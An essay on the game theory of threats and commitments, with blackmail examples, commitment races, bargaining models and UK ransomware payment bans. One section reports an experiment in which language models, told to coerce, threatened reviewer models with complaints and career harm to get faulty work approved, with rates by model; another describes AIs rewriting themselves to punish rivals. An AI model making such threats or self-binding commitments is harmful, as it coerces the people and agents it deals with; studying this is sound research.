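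A man-made threat can also be unresponsive by accident. Suppose a programmer writes a program to exploit people who give in and means it to skip people who never pay, but makes a mistake in the part that checks. The program then attacks people who refuse just as often as people who pay, so Bob's reputation for refusing doesn't protect him.

A person can also become unresponsive without planning to. A child who finds that tantrums bring sweets may grow up into a man who really can't control his temper. He never predicted how his victims would respond, but he might have been calmer when he threatened Bob if other people had given in to him less.

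In such mixed cases, Bob can ask how likely the man would have been to threaten him if he had been known to refuse. If the probability is 30%, Bob loses 30 on average with this man if he is known for refusing, and 10 if he is known for paying. He should treat the man as a natural boulder and pay, even though the threat is mostly due to people's habit of paying. If the probability is 5%, he should refuse. The threshold is again 10%, the ratio of the demand to the damage.

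Bob often won't know whether he faces a genuine Mallory or an Alice who has made herself blind, so he has to give both the same answer. If genuine Mallorys are common enough that he gives in, Alices have a reason to make themselves blind.

A rule that depends on a threatener's origin also gives threateners a reason to lie about it. If bandits demand half of a village's grain but would really rather kill the farmers and take all of it, then by Schelling's definition they are giving a warning, and farmers who refuse only threats will hand over half. Bandits who would never risk a fight will therefore pretend to be eager for one, and the farmers have to guess which kind they are facing.

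### Messengers who can't negotiate

A threatener can send something unresponsive, such as a messenger with no authority to discuss the terms, instead of becoming unresponsive itself. A commenter on Samin's essay suggested this and compared it to customer service staff who keep their jobs by sending angry customers away with nothing and never passing a call to a manager.

According to one reply, the agent that matters is whoever sent the messenger and stands to benefit. That is right if Alice sends an assistant to Bob alone, since she won't bother if she expects him to refuse. But a company that gives a whole call centre the same instructions responds to how customers behave on average, so one stubborn customer won't change them. Alice may also stop caring about the money, for example if she is in prison by the time her assistant reaches Bob, but the assistant will still have orders to expose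 him.

Bob can use a messenger too, such as a lawyer who receives all his post and has orders never to pay a blackmailer. If Alice has already sent an assistant with orders never to back down, the assistant exposes Bob. Bob loses 100 and Alice loses 6, although both would have called it off if they could.

### The same reasoning on both sides

Alice and Bob each tried to make their own behavior fixed so that the other would have to adapt to it. Bob hired the lawyer to show Alice that threatening him was pointless, and Alice sent the assistant to show Bob that refusing was pointless.

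DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, uses this symmetry to argue against the policy of making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. The policy is supposed to work because the other side will look at it and choose the best response. DiGiovanni asks why the other side should do that. The person with the fair policy avoids choosing it in response to the other side's policy because he doesn't want to be exploited, and the other side may reason the same way. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk raised the same objection under Samin's essay and doubted that Yudkowsky's solution prevents threats.

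The problem would disappear if everyone capable of making serious threats reasoned alike, because Bob could then assume that adopting the fair policy also settled what Alice would do. DiGiovanni doesn't expect such close agreement. Two agents trying to follow the same decision theory may still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents. The best way to bargain depends on the opponents an agent is likely to meet, so even very capable agents won't necessarily arrive at the same method.

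If neither Alice nor Bob can find out in time what the other has decided, Alice has the advantage. She still profits on average from binding herself if she thinks Bob is more than 40% likely to pay. Bob gains nothing by binding himself to refuse, because she can't learn of it, and he loses an extra 90 if she has bound herself too.

### Commitment races

If each side wants its commitment in place before the other decides, both have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this race between agents who consider only the consequences of their actions and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw the steering wheel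 out of the window wins.

An agent can commit "first" without committing earlier in time, because the other side gives in to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. An agent can therefore lose the race to commit by learning about the other side too soon, even if it learns only by thinking hard about what the other side will do. If Bob works out that Alice has probably bound herself already, he will want to give in. So he might prefer to bind himself before he has thought it through, and Alice might too. They would make better commitments if they both took longer, but each is afraid to wait in case the other doesn't.

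In Kokotajlo's main example, two artificial intelligences each think for a while about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anybody who bullies them. But they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, where that solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

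Both sides can make reasonable demands that still conflict. In an invented example, two agents have 100 litres of fuel to divide, and one can use no more than 50. The Nash solution gives each agent 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of what it could use, which is about 33 for the agent with the 50-litre limit and 67 for the other. If each has committed to fight for the larger of its two possible shares, their demands total about 117 litres.

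*The Commitment Races problem* also considers the objection that clever agents would see the disaster coming and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the advantage of committing early pushes them to commit before they are clever enough. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI system could bind itself by changing its code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so. It might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. He adds that people do make brutal threats where there is no authority to stop them. He remembers a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and imagines how badly that could have gone if she had been able to bind herself to it.

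DiGiovanni isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, and objects only to some of the arguments for being confident that they will.

One such argument is that agents who follow updateless decision theory don't need to race to commit first. They can always do whatever a wiser version of their past self would have wanted to commit to, so they can keep learning without weakening their position. DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent foolish commitments, such as one made by an agent that hadn't yet thought of some impartial way to divide the gains. But if two updateless agents both refuse to let the other's demand influence their own, they are playing Chicken without responding to each other's choices. Each will go straight if it was confident enough beforehand that the other would swerve.

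In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who can't see the other's choice should go straight if he is more than about 95% sure that the other will swerve. At that point, the chance of winning 5 just makes up for the small risk of losing 100 instead of 1. If both drivers start out 96% sure, both go straight and crash. Both calculated correctly, but their beliefs about each other were wrong.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could escape the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is only that the proposal keeps a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster.

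### What might favour the target

The commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks several things might break the symmetry. For instance, targets can cooperate with one another, which would favour a world without threats. But other differences could favour threateners, and the commenter doubts that those that favour targets are strong enough to rely on.

Modest demands have an advantage too. DiGiovanni notes that unfair demands are riskier than fair ones because fewer kinds of agents will accept them, and that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical ideas of fairness. Aggressive demands should therefore be less common. But an agent that doesn't mind conflict much, or feels sure that others will back down, may still find them worth the risk.

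Yudkowsky argues that the target can always behave like a rock. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a question posted on LessWrong, quotes him as saying that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless somebody is willing to accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. In his example, two players choose between cooperating, defecting and a third option, "Nuke", which makes both of them lose 100. One player might demand to defect while the other cooperates, and threaten to use Nuke otherwise. He would have no reason to threaten a rock, because a rock can't respond. A target should therefore be able to respond to offers that benefit both sides while ignoring threats.

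The questioner imagines a player who nukes rocks. This player wants his other victims to see that turning into a rock won't save them, and he accepts an occasional nuclear exchange to keep them obedient.

With Bob's figures, this can be worthwhile. Suppose Alice can approach a hundred people, of whom sixty pay. If she leaves the forty refusers alone, she makes 540. If she threatens and exposes them, that costs her 240 and she makes only 300. She still comes out ahead if doing so stops at least twenty-seven of the sixty from becoming refusers. She is then in effect in the same position as Mallory, and like him she profits as long as more than 40% of people pay. Being a rock protects Bob from her only if many others become rocks too.

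Another idea of Yudkowsky's is meant to limit the damage when both sides are stubborn. If the other side rejects what you consider fair, you offer something worse for you and very slightly worse for them, and repeat this until you agree. Neither side gains by starting with a greedier demand. The final deal wastes something, but it is better than a fight.

DiGiovanni objects that the other side has to agree to this procedure. In his example, an AI system called Clippy is sure that its rival, Friendly, will back down if there is any danger of a real fight. Joining the procedure would remove that danger, and Friendly might then demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy joins. But to check that promise, Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which is harder to verify than an ordinary commitment.

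### A few who really are obstinate

Alice doesn't have to give up control over her threat if she can pretend to have done so. Suppose she sends a letter exactly like Mallory's, but would drop the matter if Bob refused. When Bob decides after the letter has arrived, he should pay if more than one in ten such letters comes from someone who, like Mallory, would carry out the threat.

With five Mallorys in the hundred, forty-five Alices can send the letter before the share of genuine threats falls to a tenth. If fewer wrote, Bob would always pay and more would join in. If more wrote, he would always refuse and some would stop. The situation is stable when forty-five write and Bob pays one letter in ten, which on average just covers each Alice's cost of 1. Bob's total loss is then 500, compared with 50 if he could recognise the five Mallorys. There can be nine imitators for each Mallory, so if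 there were more than ten Mallorys in the hundred, every Alice could imitate them and Bob would pay them all.

The economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published a bargaining model in 2000 in which this kind of imitation takes place over time. Two people divide a sum of money, and both lose from delay. Each has a small chance of being an obstinate type, who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A rational bargainer would get a worse deal if she showed that she was flexible, so she copies the obstinate type and holds out. The negotiation becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in.

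Suppose each side demands 60% of the money, and delay reduces the value of any settlement by 10% a year. A bargainer who gives in now gets 40%, so waiting costs her 4 percentage points a year. If the other side gives in first, she gets 20 points more. She therefore breaks even by waiting if the other side gives in at a rate of 20% a year, and the same is true for her opponent. The longer nobody gives in, the surer each becomes that the other is obstinate. If each had a 1% chance of being obstinate at the start, both become certain after about twenty-three years. Flexible bargainers average only 40% each, no more than if they had given in at once, and delay reduces the total value by roughly a fifth.

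Almost all of this waste comes from people who are only pretending to be obstinate. In Abreu and Gul's model, if the two sides can choose among many possible demands, the delay shrinks towards zero as truly obstinate people become rarer, and the more patient side gets the larger share. Even then, what each side gets depends on how long each could keep pretending.

### Games that commitments can't change

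In some situations, nobody gains by binding themselves. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, look for such situations among games where players can make *absolute commitments*, which are irrevocable and can depend on what the other players have committed to. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain outside their creator's control, come close because anyone can read them and nobody can cancel them.

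Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the idea with the letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate may deter an attack if the enemy knows about the order. But an enemy who could read the letters might commit first, announcing that it will strike if they order retaliation. The prime minister would then be safer not ordering it.

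They call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if its equilibrium outcomes stay the same when players can make such commitments, in any order. Bob's game with Alice is not resilient. If neither can commit, Alice gains nothing by exposing Bob after a refusal, so he would refuse, and she doesn't write. If she can commit first, she collects her 10. If Bob can commit before her, he can bind himself to refuse, so she doesn't write.

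A game is trivially resilient if all the players have the same favourite outcome and would reach it anyway. In most other cases, it is hard to tell whether a game is resilient. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that an efficient method for checking every game is unlikely to exist, though there is one for games with two players who can see all the earlier moves. They also prove that a game that is resilient when several players can commit is still resilient when fewer can.

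Similar games can differ in this respect, as two escrow schemes show. Both hold a buyer's money until he has received the goods. In one, buyer and seller each put down a deposit, and a program checks whether the seller sent the right digital item. Buyers who dispute a correct delivery lose their deposit. Suppose an item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 50 and the deposit is 20. The seller can commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. If the buyer goes along, he loses his deposit and gains 30 instead of the 50 he would gain from an honest trade, but if he refuses, he gains nothing. The seller earns no extra money from the attack, so only a seller who is at least slightly malicious would attempt it.

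The other scheme is resilient. When buyer and seller disagree, it calls on an outside judge who is usually, but not always, right. A seller who forced the buyer into a false complaint would risk losing the case, so he has no reason to try. Under the scheme's deposit rules, his threat wouldn't sway the buyer anyway.

A third party can sometimes protect the target by committing to something that makes the threat unattractive to carry out. In Landis and Schwartzbach's three-player example, this works if the third party commits before the threatener. If it commits last, the others know that it will do whatever suits it best at that point, so the threat remains effective.

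An attack is worthwhile only if the threatener can commit to a harm and there is an outcome it prefers to the normal one. If Bob had no way of paying, his game would become resilient, because neither he nor Alice could do better than when she leaves him alone.

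## How can a target tell whether a threat depended on its predicted reply?

If Bob is known for refusing blackmailers and receives a threatening letter anyway, the letter's arrival is evidence about who sent it. Suppose five of a hundred potential threateners are Mallorys, who threaten people regardless of how they expect them to reply. The rest are Alices, who threaten people they expect to pay but also wrongly threaten 2% of refusers. The letter is then about 72% likely to come from a Mallory. If Bob were known for paying, the chance would be only 5%.

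This is a *selection effect*. A Mallory is certain to write to a refuser and an Alice is only 2% likely to, so receiving a letter multiplies the odds that the sender is a Mallory by fifty. If the Alices were wrong 10% of the time, a letter would multiply those odds by only ten, and the chance that the sender is a Mallory would be about 34%.

States' threats show a similar effect. Researchers have long disagreed about how often states succeed in deterring their opponents in disputes, and some have claimed that there are hardly any clear successes. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that these researchers overlooked how states get into disputes. A state that fears a firm response can stay out, so one that challenges a firm defender anyway is likely to be determined. Threats made after the challenge therefore tend to fail in the cases where they are most credible. Fearon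 (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, had already used a model of crises to revise the common view that threats work better when the balance of power or interests favours the state making them.

### Why Bob can't act on the 72%

The sender of a letter is probably a Mallory only as long as Bob wouldn't pay. If he reasoned that he should therefore pay whoever writes, the Alices would foresee this and write too, and the chance that a letter came from a Mallory would fall back to 5%.

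He therefore needs evidence that distinguishes one letter from another. It has to be common among Mallorys and hard for Alices to fake.

Suppose Bob pays anyone who shows a certain sign and refuses everyone else. A share *t* of blind threateners show the sign, and a share *f* of responsive ones can fake it. Compared with refusing everyone, he saves *D* − *C* with each blind threatener who shows the sign. But the responsive ones who can fake it now write to him, and he pays each of them *C*. If we ignore the Alices' mistakes and leave out unconditional harmers, paying on the sign is better than refusing everyone when

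*ut*(*D* − *C*) > *rfC*.

Suppose the hundred includes five Mallorys, four of whom show the sign, and each threat carries a demand of 10 and damage of 100. If Bob gives in only to those who show the sign, he loses 140 in total when no Alice can fake it and 615 when half of them can. He loses 500 if he refuses everyone, so giving in to the sign is better only if *f*, the share of Alices who can fake it, is below about 38%.

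The Alices' mistakes make the test slightly too strict. Even if Bob refuses, he loses 2 on average to an Alice who wrongly threatens 2% of refusers, so paying her costs him only 8 more. This raises the limit to about 47%.

The sign stops being useful if too many responsive threateners are able to fake it. The table shows the largest share at which it is still useful, with *t* at 80% and *D* at 100.

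| Share of blind threateners *u* | *C* = 10 | *C* = 25 | *C* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 38% | 13% | 4% |
| 10% | 80% | 27% | 9% |

When blind threateners are so common that Bob would otherwise pay everyone, the sign helps only if paying just those who show it works out better for him than paying everyone. With twenty Mallorys in the hundred, it does as long as fewer than 55% of the Alices can fake the sign.

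Unconditional harmers who show the sign and ask for money count against it too, because Bob would pay them for nothing.

### What makes a sign hard to fake

In the test, *f* is the share of Alices who could fake the sign, not the share who already do. If Bob looks through old letters, he may find that only Mallorys showed the sign, because Alices had no reason to fake it before he started paying people who showed it.

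If Alice knows that Bob will pay 10, she can spend 1 on the letter and up to 9 on faking the sign. If she demands 50 instead, she can spend up to 49 on faking it. Bob should therefore trust the same sign less when the demand is larger.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) describes a similar problem for defenders. In its model, a defender may value the prize it holds a lot or only a little, and it can burn money to influence a challenger. It could plan to burn money only if it values the prize highly. This plan fails unless the defender can commit to it in advance, because a defender who values the prize only a little gains more by copying the signal than the signal costs.

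Proof that Alice can't back down is weak evidence that her threat didn't depend on Bob's predicted reply, because she may have locked herself in on purpose. Bob needs to know what reply she expected before she locked herself in.

Bob might combine two signs, each of which half the Alices can fake. Neither sign passes the test alone. If 80% of Mallorys show each sign, and the signs are independent among both Mallorys and Alices, 64% of Mallorys show both but only 25% of Alices can fake both. The combination passes because 25% is below the limit, which is then about 30%. But the same Alices may be good at faking both signs. If so, half of all Alices can still fake the combination, and fewer Mallorys show it, so Bob would be worse off than with one sign.

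### Could the threatener have looked?

The strongest evidence that a threat didn't depend on Bob's predicted reply is that the threatener committed to it when it could not have known anything about him. Suppose a security company has had a copy of the disk-erasing program since before Bob owned a computer. The program's author can't have predicted his reply. If Alice wants Bob's money today, she can't fake this evidence by adding her own program to the company's old archive.

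However, she could copy the old program onto his computer herself, so he also has to find out how it reached him and who would receive the money. If the payment address differs from the one in the archived copy, somebody has reused the program and may have chosen him as a target.

Evidence of this kind is harder to get about a person. Alice can read Bob's record without leaving a trace, so finding no sign that she looked is weak evidence that she didn't. Even if she knew nothing about him, she may have predicted his reply from how dentists usually respond.

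If Bob hid his record, the Alices would have to judge him by the average, and his refusals would no longer deter them. To deter threats by refusing, he has to let threateners learn that he refuses, and then he can't assume that they didn't know.

### Form letters and personal letters

Bob can't safely treat a form letter as a sign of Mallory, because Alice can write one too. If Bob paid everyone who addressed him as "Dear Sir" and asked for a round number, nearly every Alice would write that way. Wording alone therefore fails the test with almost any mix of threateners.

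A personal letter is better evidence that the threat did depend on Bob's predicted reply. If it mentions how he answered a blackmailer last year, the sender has looked at his record, and a Mallory with only an address could not have written it. But a demand close to the most Bob could raise shows only that the sender studied his finances, not his willingness to pay. A ransomware gang can set its price from a company's published accounts without knowing how the company responds to threats. Software can also fill in names and personal details for a thousand people at once, so even a letter full of them may come from a Mallory.

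Bob can learn more by asking who else got the letter. Suppose half of the dentists in his town are known to pay and half to refuse. Mallory writes to both groups equally. If Alice mistakenly threatens only 2% of refusers, she writes almost entirely to payers. If Bob hears of five other recipients and three of them are known refusers, that result is over four thousand times more likely if the sender chose blindly, like Mallory, than if she chose as Alice does.

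To fake this, Alice would have to write to three people she expected to refuse and then expose them, which would cost her 18, twice what she would make from Bob. But if many targets rely on the same sign, she can spread the cost over all of them. Three exposures might persuade fifty other dentists to pay her. She could also write to the three without exposing them, which would cost her only 3, so Bob has to find out whether she exposed them.

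### Reading code and records

If the threatener is a program, somebody may be able to read its code and see whether the program looks up anything about its targets before it makes a demand. A program that attacks every computer it reaches doesn't respond to predictions, but its author may have released it because of a prediction. The code won't show that, or whether the author aimed the program at Bob. If Alice supplies the code, Bob has to check that it is the code actually running.

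A threatener's past behaviour may also be ambiguous. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* discusses one way that agents form mistaken beliefs about each other, such as thinking that a nuclear threat is a bluff when it is serious. A model is *unidentifiable* if other candidate models fit the available data equally well. An agent can then study the data carefully and still not know which model is right.

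Suppose Bob has always paid, and his records show ten letters, ten payments and no exposures. Ten Alices or ten Mallorys would have produced exactly these records, so more years of paying would not help him tell them apart.

The record of someone who has always refused can be ambiguous too. Ten letters followed by ten exposures might come from ten Mallorys, or from five hundred Alices whose predictions are wrong 2% of the time. Bob can't tell which if he doesn't know how many people considered threatening him.

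### Changing the policy and counting the threats

Bob can learn more by changing what threateners expect of him. Suppose he has always paid and gets twenty letters a year. He then announces that he will refuse from now on, and everyone believes him. Once the news has spread, he should get one or two letters a year if 5% of his threateners are Mallorys, but he will still get twenty if all of them are.

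Bob can use this comparison to choose the better policy even if he never works out who sent any particular letter. Ignoring unconditional harmers, the number of letters he gets as a refuser divided by the number he would get as a payer is *u* + *re*. Refusing is better if that ratio is below *C*/*D*, which is one tenth for Bob. If his letters fell from twenty to six, many of the senders must have been watching him, but the ratio would be three tenths, so he should go back to paying.

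A fall in threats may also have other causes. The police may have arrested a gang, or Bob may have announced his policy after an unusually bad year, in which case the number would probably have fallen anyway. He can compare himself with dentists who announced nothing, but if the Alices moved on to those dentists, the comparison will exaggerate the effect of his announcement. The fall may also be due to chance, since someone who averages two letters a year has about a 13% chance of getting none the next year even if the announcement changes nothing.

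If the number doesn't fall, Bob may have announced the policy too recently. Mallory's list may be years old, and the Alices may not have heard of the policy or may not believe him. They might also keep writing to convince him that refusing is pointless. All of them would benefit if he gave up the policy, but each would lose 6 by writing to him and exposing him, so each would prefer that the others do it.

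An organisation with many branches can run an experiment. It tosses a coin to decide whether each branch will pay or refuse, publishes the decisions, and counts the threats to each group. If the policy made no difference, the chance that nine or more of ten threats would go to the paying branches is about one in ninety.

The company has to vary how threateners expect it to reply, and do so before they write. If it tossed the coin after each letter arrived, it would learn whether paying stops the harm, but not whether refusing would have prevented the letter. Threateners must also believe that the branches really differ. If they think head office will always pay, they will threaten both groups equally, and the company will wrongly conclude that they are all blind.

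Showing that some threateners are responsive is much easier than showing that enough of them are for refusing to be the better policy. If five of a hundred potential threateners are Mallorys, the refusing branches should get about seven threats, and refusing is better. If ten are, the branches should get about twelve, and paying is better. Chance could easily shift either number by three. With a thousand potential threateners for each group, the expected numbers would be 69 and 118, which the company is unlikely to confuse.

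### Experiments with threats between AI agents

An experimenter can repeat an encounter between language models many times while changing one thing about it. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can persuade, deceive or coerce each other. In the coercion tests, an attacker model tried to coerce a target model. The researchers paired each of six attackers with each of three targets and ran every scenario a hundred times per pair.

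In three of the settings, the target was a reviewer who had to approve or reject something with a known fault: a software feature that broke data-protection rules, flawed code, or a scientific report that departed from its planned analysis without admitting it. The researchers told the attacker to get approval by making coercive threats and gave it tools it could use to apply pressure, but did not tell it that these gave it leverage. In the report setting, it could file complaints that would trigger a formal review of the reviewer's role, or flag the lead author, an early-career scientist whose tenure depended on the publication. The reviewer received an alert when the attacker filed something against it, so it had reason to believe further threats.

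The instruction to coerce raised the approval rate by 5.72 percentage points. In runs where the attacker attempted coercion and followed its other instructions, the rise was 14.96 points. Smith and colleagues think this figure overstates the effect, because it compares runs selected in different ways. A method that uses all the runs gives 9.5 points, or about 6 after a further correction. Attackers in the coercion runs could also keep trying after a rejection, while the other runs ended at the first decision, so some of the rise may come from having more chances.

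In the fourth setting, which had no reviewer, two assistants tried to arrange a meeting for their users. Each user preferred an hour when the other was busy, but one other hour suited both. One assistant, the attacker, could submit a damaging review of the other user or report the other assistant for misconduct. When attackers used coercion, they got their user's preferred hour in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when they negotiated fairly, but 44.7% of the coercive runs ended without a meeting.

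Among the targets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the attacker's preferred hour in 13% of runs, GPT-5.4 mini in 73%, and Gemma 4 31B in 79%. The researchers mistakenly stopped the coercion runs after eight messages instead of twelve, so some of the failed negotiations might have ended in agreement. This error mainly affects the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because 83% of its runs ended without a meeting.

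An attacker that threatened only when it expected to succeed would therefore have had good reason to threaten Gemma 4 31B and leave Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. But the experiment can't show whether attackers would do this, because the researchers told them to threaten and assigned their targets, and neither model could see the other's instructions. In the scheduling task, the attacker wasn't allowed to give up its preferred hour, like Alice's assistant, who has orders to threaten Bob and no authority to negotiate.

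The attackers' behaviour in the three review settings fits this:

| Attacker | Runs with a threat | Runs ending in approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100% | 13% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run. Since every attacker faced all three targets equally often, these models must have threatened each target in nearly every run, however likely it was to give in. The two Claude models almost never made threats, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of its runs. Only GPT-5.4 had a threat rate far enough from both 0% and 100% to have varied much between targets. Even if it did vary, GPT-5.4 might have been reacting to replies it had already received rather than predicting them.

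It is also hard to tell from the conversations whether the threats worked. Claude Opus 4.6 won approval as often as Kimi K2.6 while making almost no threats. Reviewers approved the request after a threat in 943 runs, but none gave the threat as a reason when approving. In nearly all of these runs, the reviewer either approved in its first reply or had also heard arguments. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments may have persuaded the reviewers, or may have given them a way to yield without appearing to back down. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and said it had no bearing on their decision 77% of the time.

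To find out whether threats depend on predicted replies, researchers would have to let the attacker choose whether to threaten, penalize it for each threat, and show it how the target answered earlier threats. They could then randomly vary the target's policy and record while keeping everything else the same. Oesterheld and colleagues' prompts for influencing when a model gives in would need changing, because they distinguish threats by what will happen if the target refuses rather than by why the attacker made them.

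The new experiment would use two versions of the target, one with instructions to yield and a record of yielding, and the other with instructions to refuse and a record of refusing. If the attackers read and believed these records but still threatened both versions equally often, their threats would not depend on the target's policy, at least in that setting. The researchers could check whether the attackers had read and believed the record by asking them to predict the target's reply after they had decided whether to threaten it.

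## Do bans on ransomware payments deter attackers who do not choose their victims?

When Bob announces that he will refuse, only threateners who have heard of him can react. A government that bans payments makes thousands of targets refuse at once, and it can publicise the ban. North Carolina and Florida have banned public bodies from paying ransomware gangs, which use malicious software to lock or steal an organisation's files and then demand money to unlock them or keep them private. Britain plans a similar ban.

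If victims can't pay, attacking them should be pointless, but many attackers seem to break into whatever they can.

### How attackers find their victims

Some gangs look for victims who can afford a large ransom. Information systems researcher Debabrata Dey says in the University of Kansas' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers* (2025) that hackers prefer organisations to individuals because each success earns them much more. A gang that checks what its targets can afford may also notice a law that forbids them to pay. If it then leaves them alone, it is a responsive threatener, like Alice.

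Opportunists attack any organisation whose systems have a weakness they can exploit. Neil Hare-Brown, head of STORM Guidance, thinks that hackers who don't work for a state choose targets by technical weakness, not by country or industry, and that artificial intelligence now helps them find weaknesses faster. The Ukrainian site Novosti Mira relays his comments from the BBC in *Hospitals, schools and power stations in Britain to be banned from paying ransoms to hackers* (2026). Like Mallory, these attackers respond only to what victims do on average.

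An intruder can also break in at random and then decide whether to demand a ransom. If he finds himself in a council's network, he can check whether councils are allowed to pay before he spends time locking its files. A ban could then prevent the demand, though not the break-in. But if locking the files takes $5,000 worth of effort and he hopes for $500,000, he needs only a slightly better than 1% chance of payment to make it worthwhile. According to the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025), a British government paper on reducing ransom payments, criminals can also sell stolen data or use it for fraud.

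Some attacks only look like extortion. In June 2017, NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the code victims were supposed to send was random, so the attackers couldn't have used it to work out a decryption key. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military. A payment ban would not have deterred whoever released NotPetya, but it would not have hurt the victims either, because paying restored nothing. A ban is harder to justify when attackers don't choose their victims but do unlock the files when paid.

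### The British plan

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban hospitals, councils, schools and operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs, from paying ransoms. Government departments already have a policy of not paying, according to CNA. Other medium and large companies may still pay, but they will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and tell the authorities if they pay.

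Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* cites a BBC report saying that the ban will also apply when attackers steal data without locking anything, and that organisations that pay will face sanctions, including fines.

The ban is not yet law. The government plans to include it in a National Security Bill, but gave no timetable and did not explain in its announcement how it would enforce the ban, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In an earlier public consultation, 72% of respondents favoured such a ban, and 60% expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covered. When the government responded, ministers were still considering the ban's exact scope, the penalties, whether it should apply abroad, and what to do about suppliers, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*. Respondents had disagreed about exemptions.

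Novosti Mira adds that the government will tell infrastructure operators individually that the ban covers them, and will not publish the list, for security reasons. Attackers can guess that a large power station is on the list, but may not realize that a smaller operator is too. The smaller operator will then have to refuse payment without being known for refusing, which might have kept attackers away.

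### The government's argument

The Home Office argues that ransomware is profitable only because victims are willing to pay, and that criminals spend time on an attack largely because they expect payment. If Britain became known as a country that doesn't pay, criminals would have less reason to attack it. The ministry expects attacks to continue until attackers learn that the organisations under the ban won't pay, and it expects recovery from each attack to cost more during that period than it does now.

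In January 2025 the Home Office compared six options with doing nothing, including a complete ban, a ban for public bodies and critical infrastructure, and several schemes for reporting attacks or reviewing payments. It estimated that the targeted ban would cost £2.1 million over ten years and the complete ban £5.3 million. These sums cover little more than running the scheme and reading the guidance. They leave out victims' extra recovery costs, and the ministry put no monetary value on any benefit because criminals' behaviour is too uncertain. An attack on Redcar and Cleveland council in 2020 cost about £8.7 million, by the council's estimate. A targeted ban that prevented one attack of that size would save about four times its estimated cost, but a ban that made a few recoveries much more expensive could easily cost more than it saved.

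The ministry tested what a ban might be worth if it made certain disasters less likely or less harmful. One case was WannaCry, which hit the National Health Service in 2017. But it copied itself from computer to computer, so a British law against paying would hardly have kept it out of British hospitals. The other case was a hypothetical attack on the electricity network of south-east England, taken from a study of malicious cyber activity in general rather than ransomware.

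The ministry cites industry research suggesting that victims gain little by paying. In 2023, excluding the ransom, an attack cost victims who paid an average of $5.06 million and those who refused $5.17 million. If paying saved only $110,000, most victims should refuse even when they are sure the attacker does not choose its victims. But the comparison probably understates how much paying helps, because organisations with good backups are more likely to refuse and would have lost less anyway.

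In individual cases, the ransom can be much smaller than the loss from refusing to pay. In 2018 the city of Atlanta refused to pay $51,000 and then spent $17 million rebuilding its systems, according to Dey and Lahiri in *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?* (2021). Atlanta might have had to do much of that work even if it had paid. But even if paying would have saved only a tenth of the money, the ransom would have been 3% of the avoidable loss. By the rule that applied to Bob, paying would then be the better policy for a city like Atlanta if more than 3% of its potential attackers were blind.

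### Would attackers notice?

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, held a workshop on the proposals in February 2025. According to *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* (MacColl, Mott and Ellis, 2025), the 38 participants were mostly senior people from industry, such as heads of information security, lawyers and insurers, with some officials and police. Help Net Security reports that some of them thought a targeted ban was unlikely to reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunists who don't single out Britain. They also doubted it would reduce the gangs' income, since British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world total.

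Jamie MacColl, who studies cybercrime at RUSI, made the same objection when the government confirmed its plan for a targeted ban. In RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers' ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), he calls most cybercriminals "not discerning" and does not expect a limited British ban to change how they operate. He thinks it would probably take a complete ban to get their attention.

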